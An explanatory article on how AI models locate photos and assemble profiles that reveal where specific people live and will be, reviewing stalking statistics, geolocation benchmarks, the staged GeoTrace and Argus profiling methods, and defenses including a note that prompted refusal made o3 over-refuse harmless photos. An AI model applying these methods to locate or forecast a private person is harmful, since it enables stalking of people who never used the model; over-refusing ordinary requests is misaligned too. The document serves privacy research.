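# AI prediction of where specific people are and will be: how it works, the harm it can do, and when models should refuse

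## What it means to predict where a person will be

Predicting where a person will be means using information about their past to work out where they will be later. Until recently, doing this for a particular stranger took private records, such as phone data, or a lot of patience and skill. General-purpose AI models have made it easier. They can use the contents of a photo to work out where someone took it, search the web for other things the same person has posted, and combine the results for a user with no training. The companies that build these models therefore have to decide when a model should refuse such requests.

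Nora Feld, an invented woman, posts under her own name. Over one spring she shares a few photos of breakfast on her balcony, with a church tower and a tram stop in the background. She writes that she has started work at an animal clinic. In April she mentions that her partner is working abroad until August. Her running club's online results show her by name at the Tuesday evening time trial in nine of the last eleven weeks. The club's page also gives the starting time, seven o'clock, for new members.

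None of this is secret, and it is hard to name anything Nora shouldn't have shared. But a stranger who put it all together could conclude that she lives within a street or two of that church, that she works at one of the few animal clinics nearby, that she will be at the track next Tuesday at seven, and that she will probably go home afterwards to an empty flat. Some of this may be wrong, since the balcony might belong to a friend, or Nora might have a cold that week. Still, she went to the track on nine Tuesdays out of eleven (82%), and if she doesn't come, the stranger has lost only one evening.

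Privacy researchers use the terms aggregation and the mosaic effect for this process, in which individually harmless facts combine to reveal a harmful one. Below, the target is the person whose location or movements someone wants to know, in this case Nora, and the requester is whoever asks a model about her.

### Four questions that people run together

A requester might want to know where Nora took a certain photo, where she lives, where she is now, or where she will be on Tuesday evening. These questions need different evidence, and their answers stay true for very different lengths of time, though discussions of AI and privacy often treat them as one question.

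Image geolocation is the task of working out where someone took a photo, and much of the evidence is in the picture itself, such as a tower, a tram stop or the style of the buildings. The result is where the person was at one past moment. It may have little to do with their life, since they could have taken the photo on holiday.

A single photo is rarely enough to establish where she lives, because the requester also needs some reason to think that the balcony in it is hers. Eight photos of her having breakfast on the same balcony over two months are much better evidence than one, and the conclusion may hold for years.

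A person's current location changes by the hour, so a requester who wants to find her needs recent evidence, such as a photo she posts while still sitting in a café. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) raised this worry about Instagram Stories, short-lived posts that people often share on the spot.

To predict where Nora will be on Tuesday evening, the requester has to find a pattern in earlier weeks or an announcement of a plan, because no photo of that evening exists yet. The answer is always a probability. The prediction may not need photos, since Nora's club results and the club's timetable are enough.

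Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Not Where You Think*, warning that an ordinary photo may reveal where a person was, where they regularly go, or where they can be found again. But their experiments concern only the photo, and assume an attacker who has one image and no caption, date, name or posting history. A model that does well on such a test is good at working out where photos were taken, which falls short of predicting where someone will be on a given day.

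The precision of the answer, which we can call its disclosure granularity, also matters for all four questions. "Somewhere in Portugal" and a street address both answer the question of where Nora lives, but only the street address would let a stranger find her home.

### Why the forecast matters most

To meet someone in person against her wishes, a stalker has to be in the same place at the same time. The location of an old photo shows only where she was in the past. With her home address, he still has to guess when she will be there. A live location shows where she is now, but she may leave while he travels, so it helps mainly if he is already close by. With a forecast, he has a place and time in advance, so he can come from another city and pick an hour when she is likely to be alone.

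Survey figures suggest that stalkers make some effort to work out where their victims will be. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Office on Violence Against Women's Grant Funds Used to Address Stalking* (2022) reports the results of a 2019 national survey, which defined stalking as repeated unwanted contact or behavior that causes the victim fear or substantial emotional distress, or would do so to a reasonable person. About 2.3 million people reported what the department calls traditional stalking, which covers acts such as following, watching, waiting and leaving unwanted items. Of these, 49% said the stalker had turned up at, or driven past, places without a legitimate reason to be there, and 31% said the stalker had waited for them at home, work, school or somewhere else.

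About 955,000 people (42%, overlapping with the other categories) said that the stalker had harassed their friends or family for information. This figure is probably the most relevant to AI models. A friend who is asked where the target is can refuse, lie, or warn the target. A stalker could instead ask a model that works from public posts, and the target would never find out.

A forecast from recent posts could reveal a victim's new routine even to a stalker who already knows where the victim lives and works. In the same survey, 67% of victims knew their stalker, and for 25% the stalker was a current or former partner, who would usually know the victim's home and workplace without help from a model. But about 24% of victims had changed their day-to-day activities to protect themselves or to stop the behavior, and the share rose to 34% among those who had suffered both traditional stalking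 and stalking with technology. Changes such as a new gym or a new route to work protect victims only while the stalker does not know about them.

### How common stalking is

Writers on location privacy, including Shi and colleagues, often cite the 2019 survey's estimate that 2.7 million US residents aged 16 or over were victims of stalking with technology that year. The total for stalking of every kind was 3.4 million, or 1.3% of that population.

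The 2.7 million figure counts the telephone as technology, and two thirds of these victims reported unwanted calls, voice messages or texts. About 874,000 (32%) said the stalker had monitored their activities through social media, and 394,000 (14%) said the stalker had tracked their whereabouts with an electronic device or an app. These two figures are the survey's closest measures of stalking in which technology helped someone follow a victim's life or movements. The U.S. Department of Justice also gives a narrower count of 936,000 victims of "cyberstalking", which leaves out everyone who received unwanted calls or texts. That count is too narrow for questions about location because it excludes, for example, a person who received threatening texts and also had a tracker on her car. All the interviews took place in the second half of 2019, about three years before ChatGPT was released.

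There is no newer figure for the same thing. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Supplemental Victimization Survey (SVS)* page lists collections in 2006, 2016 and 2019, with the 2019 data the latest available. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a separate survey, whose newest round covers 2023 and 2024. According to the summary in VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025), 22.5% of American women (28.8 million) and 9.7% of men (11.9 million) have been stalked at some point in their lives. On CDC's *Stalking* page, 78% of the female victims and 76% of the male victims reported being followed, watched or spied on.

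These totals vary widely between surveys. For the CDC's 2016–2017 round, VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* summary gives 13.4 million people who had experienced stalking in the preceding twelve months, 8.6 million women and 4.8 million men. The Justice Department's estimate for 2016 was 3.8 million. The same CDC round estimated that 31.2% of women had been stalked at some point in their lives, compared with 22.5% seven years later. A lifetime share can hardly fall that far so quickly, so most of the drop presumably comes from changes in the survey.

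England and Wales have more recent annual figures. The Office for National Statistics (2024) estimated that 1.5 million people aged 16 and over experienced stalking in the year ending March 2024, and described the level as fairly steady over ten years. Its bulletin of October 22, 2026 put the number at about 1.9 million, or 3.9%, for the year ending March 2026. The office reported a statistically significant rise in harassment over the previous year but did not report one in stalking, so it is too early to call the higher stalking estimate an upward trend. Because two American surveys can differ so widely, these figures also don't establish that stalking is three times as common in England and Wales as in the United States.

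Police figures are much lower than any of these. Forces in England and Wales recorded 142,918 stalking offences in the year ending June 2026, and in the American survey only 29% of victims had gone to the police. By any of these surveys, millions of people are stalked each year in the United States and probably well over a million in England and Wales, but nobody has counted how many stalkers have used an AI model.

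### How the subject reached the public

Image geolocation was a research field long before it became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini, two models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Both are vision-language models, meaning that they take images as well as text as input. They could also crop or transform a picture while reasoning, search the web, and then return to the picture. A model that carries out a task over many steps with tools like these is called an agent. Combining image input with these tools turned out to work very well for identifying where photos were taken.

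Within days, users were giving the models pictures as if playing GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess a location from street-level images. PC Gamer's *There's no need to overshare on social media* (2025) describes two of the examples that spread. In one, o3 identified a library at the University of Melbourne from a close-up of books on a shelf; the user who posted it said this took 20 seconds. In the other, the model correctly identified Suriname from cars that had the steering wheel on the left and were driving on the left side of the road, a combination few countries have.

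PetaPixel tested ChatGPT on eight of its staff's photos on April 18 and counted five right answers. That count is a little generous, because one of the five answers was a garden in Athens a mile from the real spot, and another correctly placed a snowy street in Istanbul but named the wrong district when asked for more detail. In one of the clear successes, a photo of an ice hockey game, the model could read a team's name on a jersey and an airport's name on a sign. But from a view over Medellín, it correctly guessed that the photographer had been riding in a cable car. It gave wrong answers with much the same confidence as right ones. In a more systematic test, Shi and colleagues reported in October 2026 that an inexpensive Google model placed about a quarter of 525 ordinary outdoor photos within a kilometer, for roughly 17 cents each.

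PC Gamer called the new ability a potential "doxxing and privacy nightmare". Doxxing is publishing or passing on someone's private or identifying details, such as a home address, without consent. The magazine also said a model might be able to predict a prolific poster's future movements from their feed alone. That was speculation in April 2025, since the viral examples all involved identifying where a photo was taken.

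In a statement to the news site TechCrunch, OpenAI responded to the concerns by listing good uses, including accessibility, research and finding places in an emergency. It said it had trained the models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images. A model refuses when it declines to do all or part of what the requester asked. PC Gamer pointed out that nobody had yet shown that the models would refuse to give a photo's location. A safeguard against identifying the person in a picture also does not hinder a requester who already knows who she is, and most stalkers know their victims.

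### From a trace to a response

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, divide the privacy problems of language models into five kinds, two of which apply to Nora's case. In one, a model infers something that innocuous material does not state, such as where a photo was taken. In the other, it gathers exact facts scattered across the web. In their example of gathering, ChatGPT's research agent found the name of someone's cat in a comment in a web page's code, which matters because people use pet names to recover passwords. In both kinds, the person exposed has typically never used the model, so the privacy settings that AI companies offer their users don't protect her. Researchers have paid these problems little attention. Of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025, Mireshghallah and Li found that 92% dealt with models memorizing their training data or with cryptographic protection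 of users' chats.

Getting from Nora's balcony to an unwanted meeting takes a chain of steps in which someone gathers facts and draws inferences from them. They start with a public trace, which is anything openly available that bears on where she was, is or will be, and use it to work out a place. They then combine places and other facts into a profile that includes a home, a workplace and a weekly routine. The profile also needs a name. Nora's race results supply hers, but someone who holds an anonymous movement record has to attach a name to it, which researchers call re-identification. Once they know a person's name and routine, they can forecast where that person will be. The forecast makes harm easier, and the prospect of harm calls for some response.

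A requester can start partway along the chain. Nora's former boyfriend would already have her name, and perhaps her address, and would want only the forecast. Safeguards can also apply at any step. Nora could crop the church tower out of her photo. Her club could print initials in its results, which would barely inconvenience the other runners. A model could refuse to predict where she will be on Tuesday, or it could name the city in a photo but withhold the street. But refusing to tell a man where his grandmother stood in a picture from 1962 would be over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the model should have answered.

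## How a model works out where a photo was taken

Early image geolocation programs were built only for that task. Some divided the Earth's surface into cells and learned to assign each photo to one. Others compared a new photo with a large collection of pictures whose locations were known. General-purpose vision-language models don't need such a collection, because they combine the visible details in a picture with geographical knowledge from their training. They have also become more accurate than the dedicated systems. On Im2GPS3k, a standard set of 3,000 Flickr photos, the dedicated system PIGEON placed 11.3% within a kilometer of the right spot, according to results collected in *SpotAgent* (2026). In *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 placed 19.2% of the same photos within half a kilometer.

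### From clues to a point

Shi and colleagues built an attack called GeoTrace that separates the reasoning into stages. The model first lists clues to the location in the picture, without naming a place. The list covers signs and their language, buildings and road fittings, plants and climate, how densely built up the area looks, and anything that rules a region out. The model then chooses the most likely country, then the state or province, city, neighborhood and finally street, using web searches to check its choices against the list. If the clues aren't enough to narrow the location beyond a city, the model is supposed to stop there.

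One example is a photo of a shopping district with its holiday lights up, taken from above. The road markings and the style of the buildings suggested an American suburb. Two shop signs were readable and a third was faint in the distance. All three chains have branches elsewhere, but the model found a development in Austin, Texas, that had all of them. It gave coordinates and named the apartment building where the photographer had been, looking south from an upper floor. Someone who posts the view from their window could reveal their address this way.

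Plants and climate can narrow a photo's location to a region, but finding the exact spot usually requires a small, local detail. When Gemini 3 Flash, an inexpensive Google model, placed a photo within a kilometer, signs appeared in its reasoning in 69% of cases and small street fixtures in 66%. When it placed a photo only roughly, its reasoning relied more on the type of environment (80%), plants (75%) and climate (75%).

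These counts come from the model's own account of its reasoning, which may not match what produced the answer. Altering the picture gives better evidence. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) covered up a steel cross in a photo of a church in Suzhou, China. OpenAI's o3 had identified the church from the original photo, but it could name only the city from the altered one. Covering the main clue in a photo from Cleveland made no difference, because a waterfront and some railroad tracks were enough to locate it.

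Luo and colleagues also categorized the clues behind 596 answers that named the right metropolitan area. The ten most common categories included license plates, street signs, house numbers and municipal trash bins, which few people would think to crop out.

Web search does not reliably improve a model's guesses. When Shi and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini where each photo came from, it placed 7.6% within a kilometer of the right spot. This rose to 11.1% with web search and 17.0% with the full staged method. But search alone slightly lowered the share placed within 25 kilometers, from 39.2% to 37.5%. *REVERSE* (2026) describes two ways a search can go wrong. The model may crop an unhelpful part of the picture and follow the results to the wrong place, or it may find the right place and fail to tell it apart from similar ones. According to *Thinking with Map* (2026), some researchers think general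 search tools help very little. The best result in favor of tools comes from Luo and colleagues, who gave 50 American street views to o3. It placed 17 of them within 564 meters with tools and eight without.

### How researchers score the answers

The most common measure is the share of photos that a model places within a chosen distance. For $N$ photos, where $d_i$ is the distance between the guess and the true location of photo $i$, the share within $r$ kilometers is

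$$\text{Leakage@}r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[d_i \le r]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the guess is close enough and 0 if it isn't. Some papers call the same quantity recall or accuracy. By convention, a guess within one kilometer counts as finding the right street, within 25 kilometers the right city, and within 200 kilometers the right region. One kilometer is generous for a street, since a circle with that radius covers about three square kilometers, where tens of thousands of people may live in a dense city.

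Average errors can be misleading. In the GeoTrace tests, Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 9 kilometers but a mean error of 521 kilometers, because a few guesses landed on the wrong continent. Many papers also report a score modeled on the game GeoGuessr, $5000\,e^{-d/1492.7}$, where $d$ is the error in kilometers. A guess one kilometer off earns 4,997 points, and a guess 25 kilometers off earns 4,917. This suits a worldwide game, but the score barely distinguishes finding someone's street from finding their city.

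Luo and colleagues wanted one number for how often a model answers and how near it gets. Their score, GLARE (Geolocation Leakage and Risk Estimate), is

$$\text{GLARE} = H(v) + v\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{A_0}{\pi\, d_{50}\,\bar d}\right)$$

where $v$ is the share of photos for which the model gives a usable answer, $d_{50}$ is its median error, $\bar d$ is its mean error, and $A_0$ is the Earth's land area, 148 million square kilometers. Before the answer, the photographer could be anywhere on land. Afterwards, the search shrinks to a circle around the guess with an area of $\pi d_{50}\bar d$. The logarithm counts how many times the answer has halved the search area, and each halving is one bit. Multiplying by $v$ allows for the photos without an answer. The remaining term, $H(v) = -v\log_2 v-(1-v)\log_2(1-v)$, is an upper limit on what the mere fact of answering could reveal, and it never exceeds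 one bit.

For GPT-5, which answered 78.4% of the time, the circle covers about 154 square kilometers. That is 19.9 halvings, and the whole formula gives 16.3 bits. Untrained people answered almost every time, but their circle covers about 16,400 square kilometers, for a score of 13.1 bits. (The published figures are 100 times larger, because the formula in the paper includes a factor of 100 to make comparison easier.)

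A low GLARE score can mean bad guesses or few guesses, and the difference matters to the person in the photo. The score is also calculated as if the requester knew nothing about the location at the start. Nora's former boyfriend already knows her city, so he would gain far fewer bits of information from the same answer.

### Photos taken around the home

Luo and colleagues designed this score for DoxBench, a test containing 500 photos that they took with iPhones in six parts of California. They staged more than 100 of the photos to resemble what people post, including selfies. The photos fall into three risk levels. Level 1 photos show an identifiable person away from home. Level 2 photos show a home or the space right around it but no identifiable person, and level 3 photos show both a home and a person. A separate group of 46 photos shows the surroundings mainly in reflections.

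For comparison, the researchers recruited 268 people online who could search the internet but had less than six months' experience of geolocation. The table gives the results for a single guess. The fourth column shows the share of all photos placed within 564 meters, a radius taken from California's privacy law.

| | Usable answers | Median error | Within 564 m | GLARE (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
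| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% | 17.0 |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% | 16.3 |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% | 16.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% | 6.1 km | 13.8% | 16.5 |
| o4-mini | 53.8% | 7.0 km | 12.1% | 11.1 |
| QvQ-Max | 66.7% | 24.0 km | 9.3% | 10.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 30.9 km | 7.5% | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% | 3.9 |
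| Claude Opus 4 | 24.0% | 30.0 km | 5.3% | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 15.6% | 3.4 km | 4.9% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.4% | 9.6 km | 4.9% | 4.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34.4% | 26.3 km | 3.5% | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 9.5% | 1.0 km | 3.3% | 2.7 |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is out of date. The best of them placed nearly one photo in five within 564 meters of where it was taken, about three times the rate of the non-experts. With three guesses, GPT-5 did this for 22.0% of photos. The error distances exclude outliers, so they understate how far off a model sometimes was.

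The riskiest photos were the hardest to place. On average, the share placed within 564 meters fell by 11.1 percentage points from level 1 to level 2, and by another 2.8 points at level 3. Luo and colleagues take this as support for their risk levels, but that seems a stretch, because how hard a photo is to place is separate from how dangerous the answer would be. A simpler explanation is that residential streets look much alike.

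### When a model gives no answer

DoxBench counts a reply as an answer only if it lists an address in the required format. Refusals, badly formatted addresses and suggestions that the user look elsewhere all count as failures to answer. The table's figures for usable answers therefore don't show how often each model refused, or establish that Claude and GPT-4o were the most cautious.

Models that gave no usable answer could often be prompted to give one. When Luo and colleagues had the models work through the visual clues first, GPT-4o answered 74% of the photos for which it had given no usable answer, and Claude Opus 4 answered 94%. Most of the new answers were poor. GPT-4o placed 11.6% of these photos within 564 meters of the true location, and Claude Opus 4 placed only 3.9%, so the models may have failed to answer at first partly because the photos were hard.

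The same model can also give usable answers far more often in one test than in another. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, asked 25 models to guess the country, city, neighborhood and exact place. GPT-4o failed to give a usable answer 11% of the time, compared with 87% in DoxBench. The two tests used different photos and worded the request differently, and either could explain the gap. Grainge and colleagues also count refusals and missing coordinates together. They attribute o4-mini's 61% failure rate mostly to refusals, and the 76% rate of Idefics, an open-source model, mostly to missing coordinates.

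Missing answers probably explain some odd accuracy figures too. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash placed 20.7% of the Im2GPS3k photos within 25 kilometers, while Jiang and colleagues got 51.2% with the same model and photos. In the lower set of results, the model placed 18.5% of photos within 10 kilometers but only 29.2% within 2,000. A model that finds the right town that often is unlikely to miss by more than 2,000 kilometers on seven photos out of ten, so presumably many of its replies contained no location. Missing answers may also have lowered that paper's scores on EarthWhere, a newer worldwide benchmark, where Gemini 3 Flash placed 10% of photos within 25 kilometers and GPT-5.2 placed 18%.

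### Attempts to block the inference

Luo and colleagues tested five defenses on DoxBench photos. Llama Guard 4, a safety filter from Meta, labeled every photo and request as safe. Instructing models to refuse requests at the three risk levels worked better, but it led o3 to over-refuse. Its answer rate fell from 88% to zero on level 3 photos, but also from 100% to 32% on harmless ones. GPT-4.1 still answered on 98% of harmless photos, but also on 54% of level 3 photos. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the three, with its answer rate falling from 70% to 10% on level 3 photos and from 98% to 82% on harmless ones.

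The other defenses change the photo. In a small sample, blurring the revealing details by hand lowered the share of photos placed within 564 meters of where they were taken from about 37% to 11%, averaged across three models. The researchers call this effect limited, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still placed a quarter of the blurred photos that closely, but the reduction is large for one person with one photo.

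Visual noise was less useful. The researchers tested noise computed to provoke a refusal, but on only five photos. It stopped all the precise answers, but it also left the models unable to read a road sign or count street lights. Plain random noise had erratic effects. In one photo, moderate noise caused o3 to misread the street names "Edgewood" and "Norwood" as "Englewood" and "Dogwood", which led to a wrong guess. In some cases heavier noise brought the guess closer again, because the model used other clues instead of the text. Shi and colleagues had more success with edits that point to a false location.

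### Why some photos are easier than others

DoxBench covers one state, and many older collections contain many landmarks. Shi and colleagues therefore gathered their 525 outdoor photos from six world regions, with the most from North America (199) and the fewest from Africa (39). An automatic filter removed pictures that resembled landmarks, and then people removed any remaining landmarks and anything else that directly gave away the location, though many shop and road signs remained.

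Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.71% of these photos within one kilometer of where they were taken, 58.48% within 25 kilometers and 94.86% within 2,500 kilometers. GPT-5-mini placed 16.95% within one kilometer and 48.38% within 25 kilometers. The run cost about $95 with Gemini and $64 with GPT-5-mini.

The one-kilometer figures may be somewhat too high. Of the 525 photos, 319 came from Im2GPS3k and another old public collection, and *LocationAgent* (2026) warns that such pictures may have been in models' training data. Still, Jiang and colleagues got similar results from a different source, 2,524 street photos from places where people had checked in on the app Foursquare. Without a staged method, Gemini 3 Flash placed 14.9% of them within 500 meters, 23.3% within two kilometers and 54.7% within 25 kilometers.

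The kind of photo can matter more than the choice of model. In tests by Grainge and colleagues, GPT-4.1 placed 61% of photos from a set chosen to resemble social media posts within one kilometer of where they were taken, compared with 19.1% of photos from Im2GPS3k. On 500 street views from around the world, it placed only 11.6% even within 100 kilometers. The researchers suspect the gap comes from the models' training data. Text in the pictures seems at least as likely a cause, since about 85% of the photos resembling social media posts contained some.

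GPT-4.1 placed just 13.8% of the DoxBench photos within 564 meters. That limit is stricter, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference. A photo of Nora's lunch, with the restaurant's name on the menu, would be much easier to place than a photo of her front door.

People also caption their photos, but DoxBench and GeoTrace don't include captions. For *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) built KoreaGEO, a set of 1,080 Korean street views, and paired each picture with two captions written by o3. One was vague, such as a remark about a convenience store near a subway, and the other named the place or somewhere nearby, as people do when they check in.

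Vague captions made little difference, and they made several models slightly worse. With a vague caption, the share of photos that Gemini 2.5 Pro placed within a kilometer rose from 15.9% to 16.6%, while GPT-4o's share fell from 7.6% to 5.8%. With a revealing caption, which named a place, Gemini reached 56.5% and GPT-4o 46.2%. A model needs little skill to use a revealing caption. Llama 3.2, one of the weakest models on pictures alone, went from placing 28% of photos within 20 kilometers to placing 83%.

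### Where the method fails

In KoreaGEO, the models did slightly better on indoor photos than outdoor ones, placing 37.4% within 20 kilometers against 33.1% outdoors. This is probably because the indoor photos came from a street-view service, which photographs places open to the public, where there is often something to read. The result doesn't apply to private rooms such as bedrooms. Luo and colleagues left out private interiors for legal and ethical reasons, and every GeoTrace photo is outdoors, so how well models can locate a photo taken inside someone's home remains an open question.

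Models can rarely work out a location from a reflection. DoxBench includes photos with reflections because of a 2019 case in which a stalker used the reflection in a woman's eyes to find out where she lived. On average, the models placed 3.5% of these photos within 564 meters of where they were taken. In one of their successes, o3 used the buildings mirrored in a self-driving car's sensor to work out which district of Los Angeles the car was in.

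Models also do badly on rural photos. In KoreaGEO they placed 37.4% of urban scenes within 20 kilometers but only 13.6% of rural ones. When a photo held few clues, they tended to guess a big city, especially Seoul. Wang and colleagues measured this tendency with Shannon entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of a model's guesses that went to city $i$. A low value means the guesses are concentrated in a few cities. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.06, the same as a model that spread its guesses evenly over 33 cities. The Chinese model Qwen2-VL scored 1.91, equivalent to about four cities. A quarter of the photos came from Seoul, so some concentration is correct, but Qwen2-VL's guesses were far too concentrated.

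Jiang and colleagues describe the same tendency worldwide and call it a perceptual shortcut. Given a blurred sign or a familiar style of building, a model guesses a region that appears often in its training data. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) also reports a severe gap in accuracy between developed and developing regions, and found that models seldom recovered from a wrong first guess. People in small towns and poorer countries may get some protection from this for now, but they are still at risk from confident wrong answers, which could send a stalker to the wrong person's home.

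### How newer models compare

Models did worst on street views in 2025 but have since improved. Mukherjee and colleagues tested models at 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities, letting them turn and move up to eight times before guessing. Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 5 kilometers and named the right city half the time. Six volunteers with beginner or intermediate GeoGuessr experience had a median error of 996 kilometers and named the right city 7% of the time. When the model instead got four fixed views stitched into one image, its median error was 119 kilometers. All the locations were near city centers, so the test was easier than the worldwide one from 2025.

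*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang et al., November 2026) compared 23 models with finalists from the GeoGuessr world championships. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points over 42 championship rounds, while the better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770. Those scores correspond to errors of 207 and 70 kilometers. The players had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map. Across all the models, 46% of championship attempts scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or declined to guess. Claude Fable 5 ranked in the middle partly because it ran out of steps in 15 of the 42 rounds. Opus 4.8 scored higher, at 4,646 points, when it could only turn and zoom.

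Precise answers remain much harder than rough ones. On questions that asked for the name of a place, the five best models got the country right 82% to 89% of the time and the street right 27% to 45% of the time (three to five of the eleven street questions). But these models had only the scene around a single starting point and could not search the web. A requester who has several photos from the same place can check the clues in one against those in another.

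## How scattered posts become a profile with a name, a home and a routine

A requester can also turn separate posts into a profile by checking one trace against another. If the requester knows Nora's account, they can use her posts to work out her home, workplace and weekly habits. If they instead have an unnamed movement record, such as a phone's location history, they can already see the home, workplace and habits but have to find out whose they are. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on invented people, volunteers, or people who had never hidden their names.

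### What ordinary comments give away

The early work used text alone. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection on their commute, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers are known for this maneuver. The writer hadn't named any place and probably didn't realize that the comment revealed one.

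The researchers read 520 Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments, and recorded what they could tell about each person's location, age, job, income and four other attributes. They then gave the comments to nine models. GPT-4's first answer matched the researchers' for 85.5% of the attributes and 86.2% of the locations. Using the models took about 1/100 of the money and 1/240 of the time that the human readers needed.

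Nobody asked the Reddit users whether these conclusions were true, so the percentages measure agreement with careful human readers. Unlike GPT-4, those readers could search the web and see which forums the comments came from.

Deleting place names only partly protects people. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that removed locations, organizations, dates and similar details, and GPT-4 still got about 55% of the locations right. For attributes that the human readers had found very easy to spot, the deletions cut GPT-4's accuracy from 85.0% to 43.9%. For attributes of medium difficulty, accuracy fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%, because the model could still use slang and context.

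### Combining clues across posts

Most people post photos as well as text, and the photos can contain information that the text doesn't. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six models on more than 500 synthetic profiles, with and without the photos. One model, Qwen, scored 1.28 out of 100 at describing the person's appearance without the photos and 33.93 with them.

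It is harder to work out a fact that no single post contains. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built SopriBench to test this. It has 50 synthetic users, 500 posts and 1,569 images. They first studied 318 real accounts on Instagram and the Chinese app Rednote to see how people unintentionally reveal private facts in everyday posts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote a hidden profile for each synthetic user, with 28 attributes such as home address, occupation and daily routine, and planned which posts would reveal some of them. Seven people corrected the generated images.

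The posts leak 781 attributes, or about 16 per user. For 8.0% of these attributes, a post gives the answer more or less directly, and for another 28.6%, a single post implies it. The remaining 63.4% can be inferred only by combining two or more posts. These shares reflect how the researchers planned the posts, so they don't show how often real accounts leak facts in this way. In the researchers' separate difficulty ratings, only 50.7% of attributes require combining posts, although the two labels have nearly the same definition.

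Peng and colleagues also built an agent called Argus to make these inferences. It first skims all of a user's posts and records the captions, any names in the text and a short description of each image. It draws no conclusions yet, since a photo of a university gate doesn't prove that the person studies there.

Argus then proposes hypotheses. Each has an attribute, a possible value, the evidence so far and a level of confidence. For example, one might be that the person's home is in a particular housing development, with weak support. Argus tests one hypothesis at a time, using a method such as reading small print in a photo or searching a map. A separate model checks whether the new evidence is actually in the post or search result, and whether it is relevant to the hypothesis.

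If the evidence is strong enough, Argus accepts the hypothesis and can use it as evidence for others. If the evidence contradicts the hypothesis, Argus drops it. If the evidence is only suggestive, Argus keeps the hypothesis open and may return to it when another post adds evidence. Argus stops when it has nothing useful left to check or has used up its budget. The final profile contains only accepted hypotheses, so if the evidence supports a city but no address, the profile gives the city.

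One synthetic user's home shows why it helps an agent to return to unanswered questions as it reads more posts. An outdoor photo shows a sign with the name of a housing development, but several cities have one by that name. Small print in a later post names a district and mentions a property-management fee. The district identifies the city, and online pictures of the development match the first photo. The fee notice suggests that the user lives there, since a visitor would be unlikely to get one. A simpler agent with the same tools noticed the sign and the notice but never connected them.

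### Scoring how much a profile exposes

To take disclosure granularity into account, Peng and colleagues devised the Privacy Exposure Score (PES), which gives more credit for precise answers and for sensitive facts:

$$\text{PES} = \frac{\sum_j g_j\, s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Here $s_j$ is the sensitivity of leaked attribute $j$, from 1 (public) to 5 (highly sensitive), and $g_j$ is the precision of the model's answer, from 0 (wrong or missing) to 1 (fully specific).

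Suppose that Nora's posts leak her home address (sensitivity 4), her weekly routine (3) and her occupation (1). Suppose also that a home location has five levels, from country through province, city and district to address, and that each level adds 0.2 to the precision. A model that finds her city and her exact occupation but misses her routine gets

$$\frac{0.6\times 4 + 0\times 3 + 1\times 1}{4+3+1} = \frac{3.4}{8} \approx 0.43$$

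If it finds her address instead of just her city, the score rises to 5/8, or about 0.63. A plain count of correct answers would be two out of three in both cases.

Argus scored 0.55 on SopriBench, compared with 0.44 for the simpler agent and 0.22 for a model given only the text. Its lead over the simpler agent was small when the text of one post revealed the answer (0.65 against 0.60) and much larger when the clues were spread across different posts (0.56 against 0.39). Without the record that links evidence across posts, Argus's score on those cross-post attributes fell to 0.38.

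Without the model that verifies evidence, Argus got more attributes at least roughly right (74%, up from 71%), but its PES fell to 0.50 because more of its answers were vague.

The score counts only the attributes that the posts really leak, and it penalizes a wrong answer no more than a missing one. This gap matters for safety because an agent could invent a home address for every cautious user without lowering its score, and the address might belong to someone else.

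The exact values also warrant some caution. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the answers, and Argus uses the same model for its main investigative work. Two people checked 546 of the judgments. Their final verdicts on precision agreed with GPT-5.5's 91.2% of the time and left the ranking of the systems unchanged. But the published scores are slightly inconsistent. Argus got 0.56 or more at every level of difficulty, so its overall score should not be as low as 0.55.

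The generated photos are fairly realistic. In one study, 104 participants correctly sorted real photos from generated ones 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

### Profiles of real people

Tests on real people avoid this problem, but someone has to establish which facts are true. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes IcebergExplorer, an agent that starts from a person's full name and main employer or university. It searches the web, reads the promising results, and adds, corrects or deletes facts in a running profile. It uses what it has learned to choose the next searches. After each round, it also looks for conclusions that follow from several facts together.

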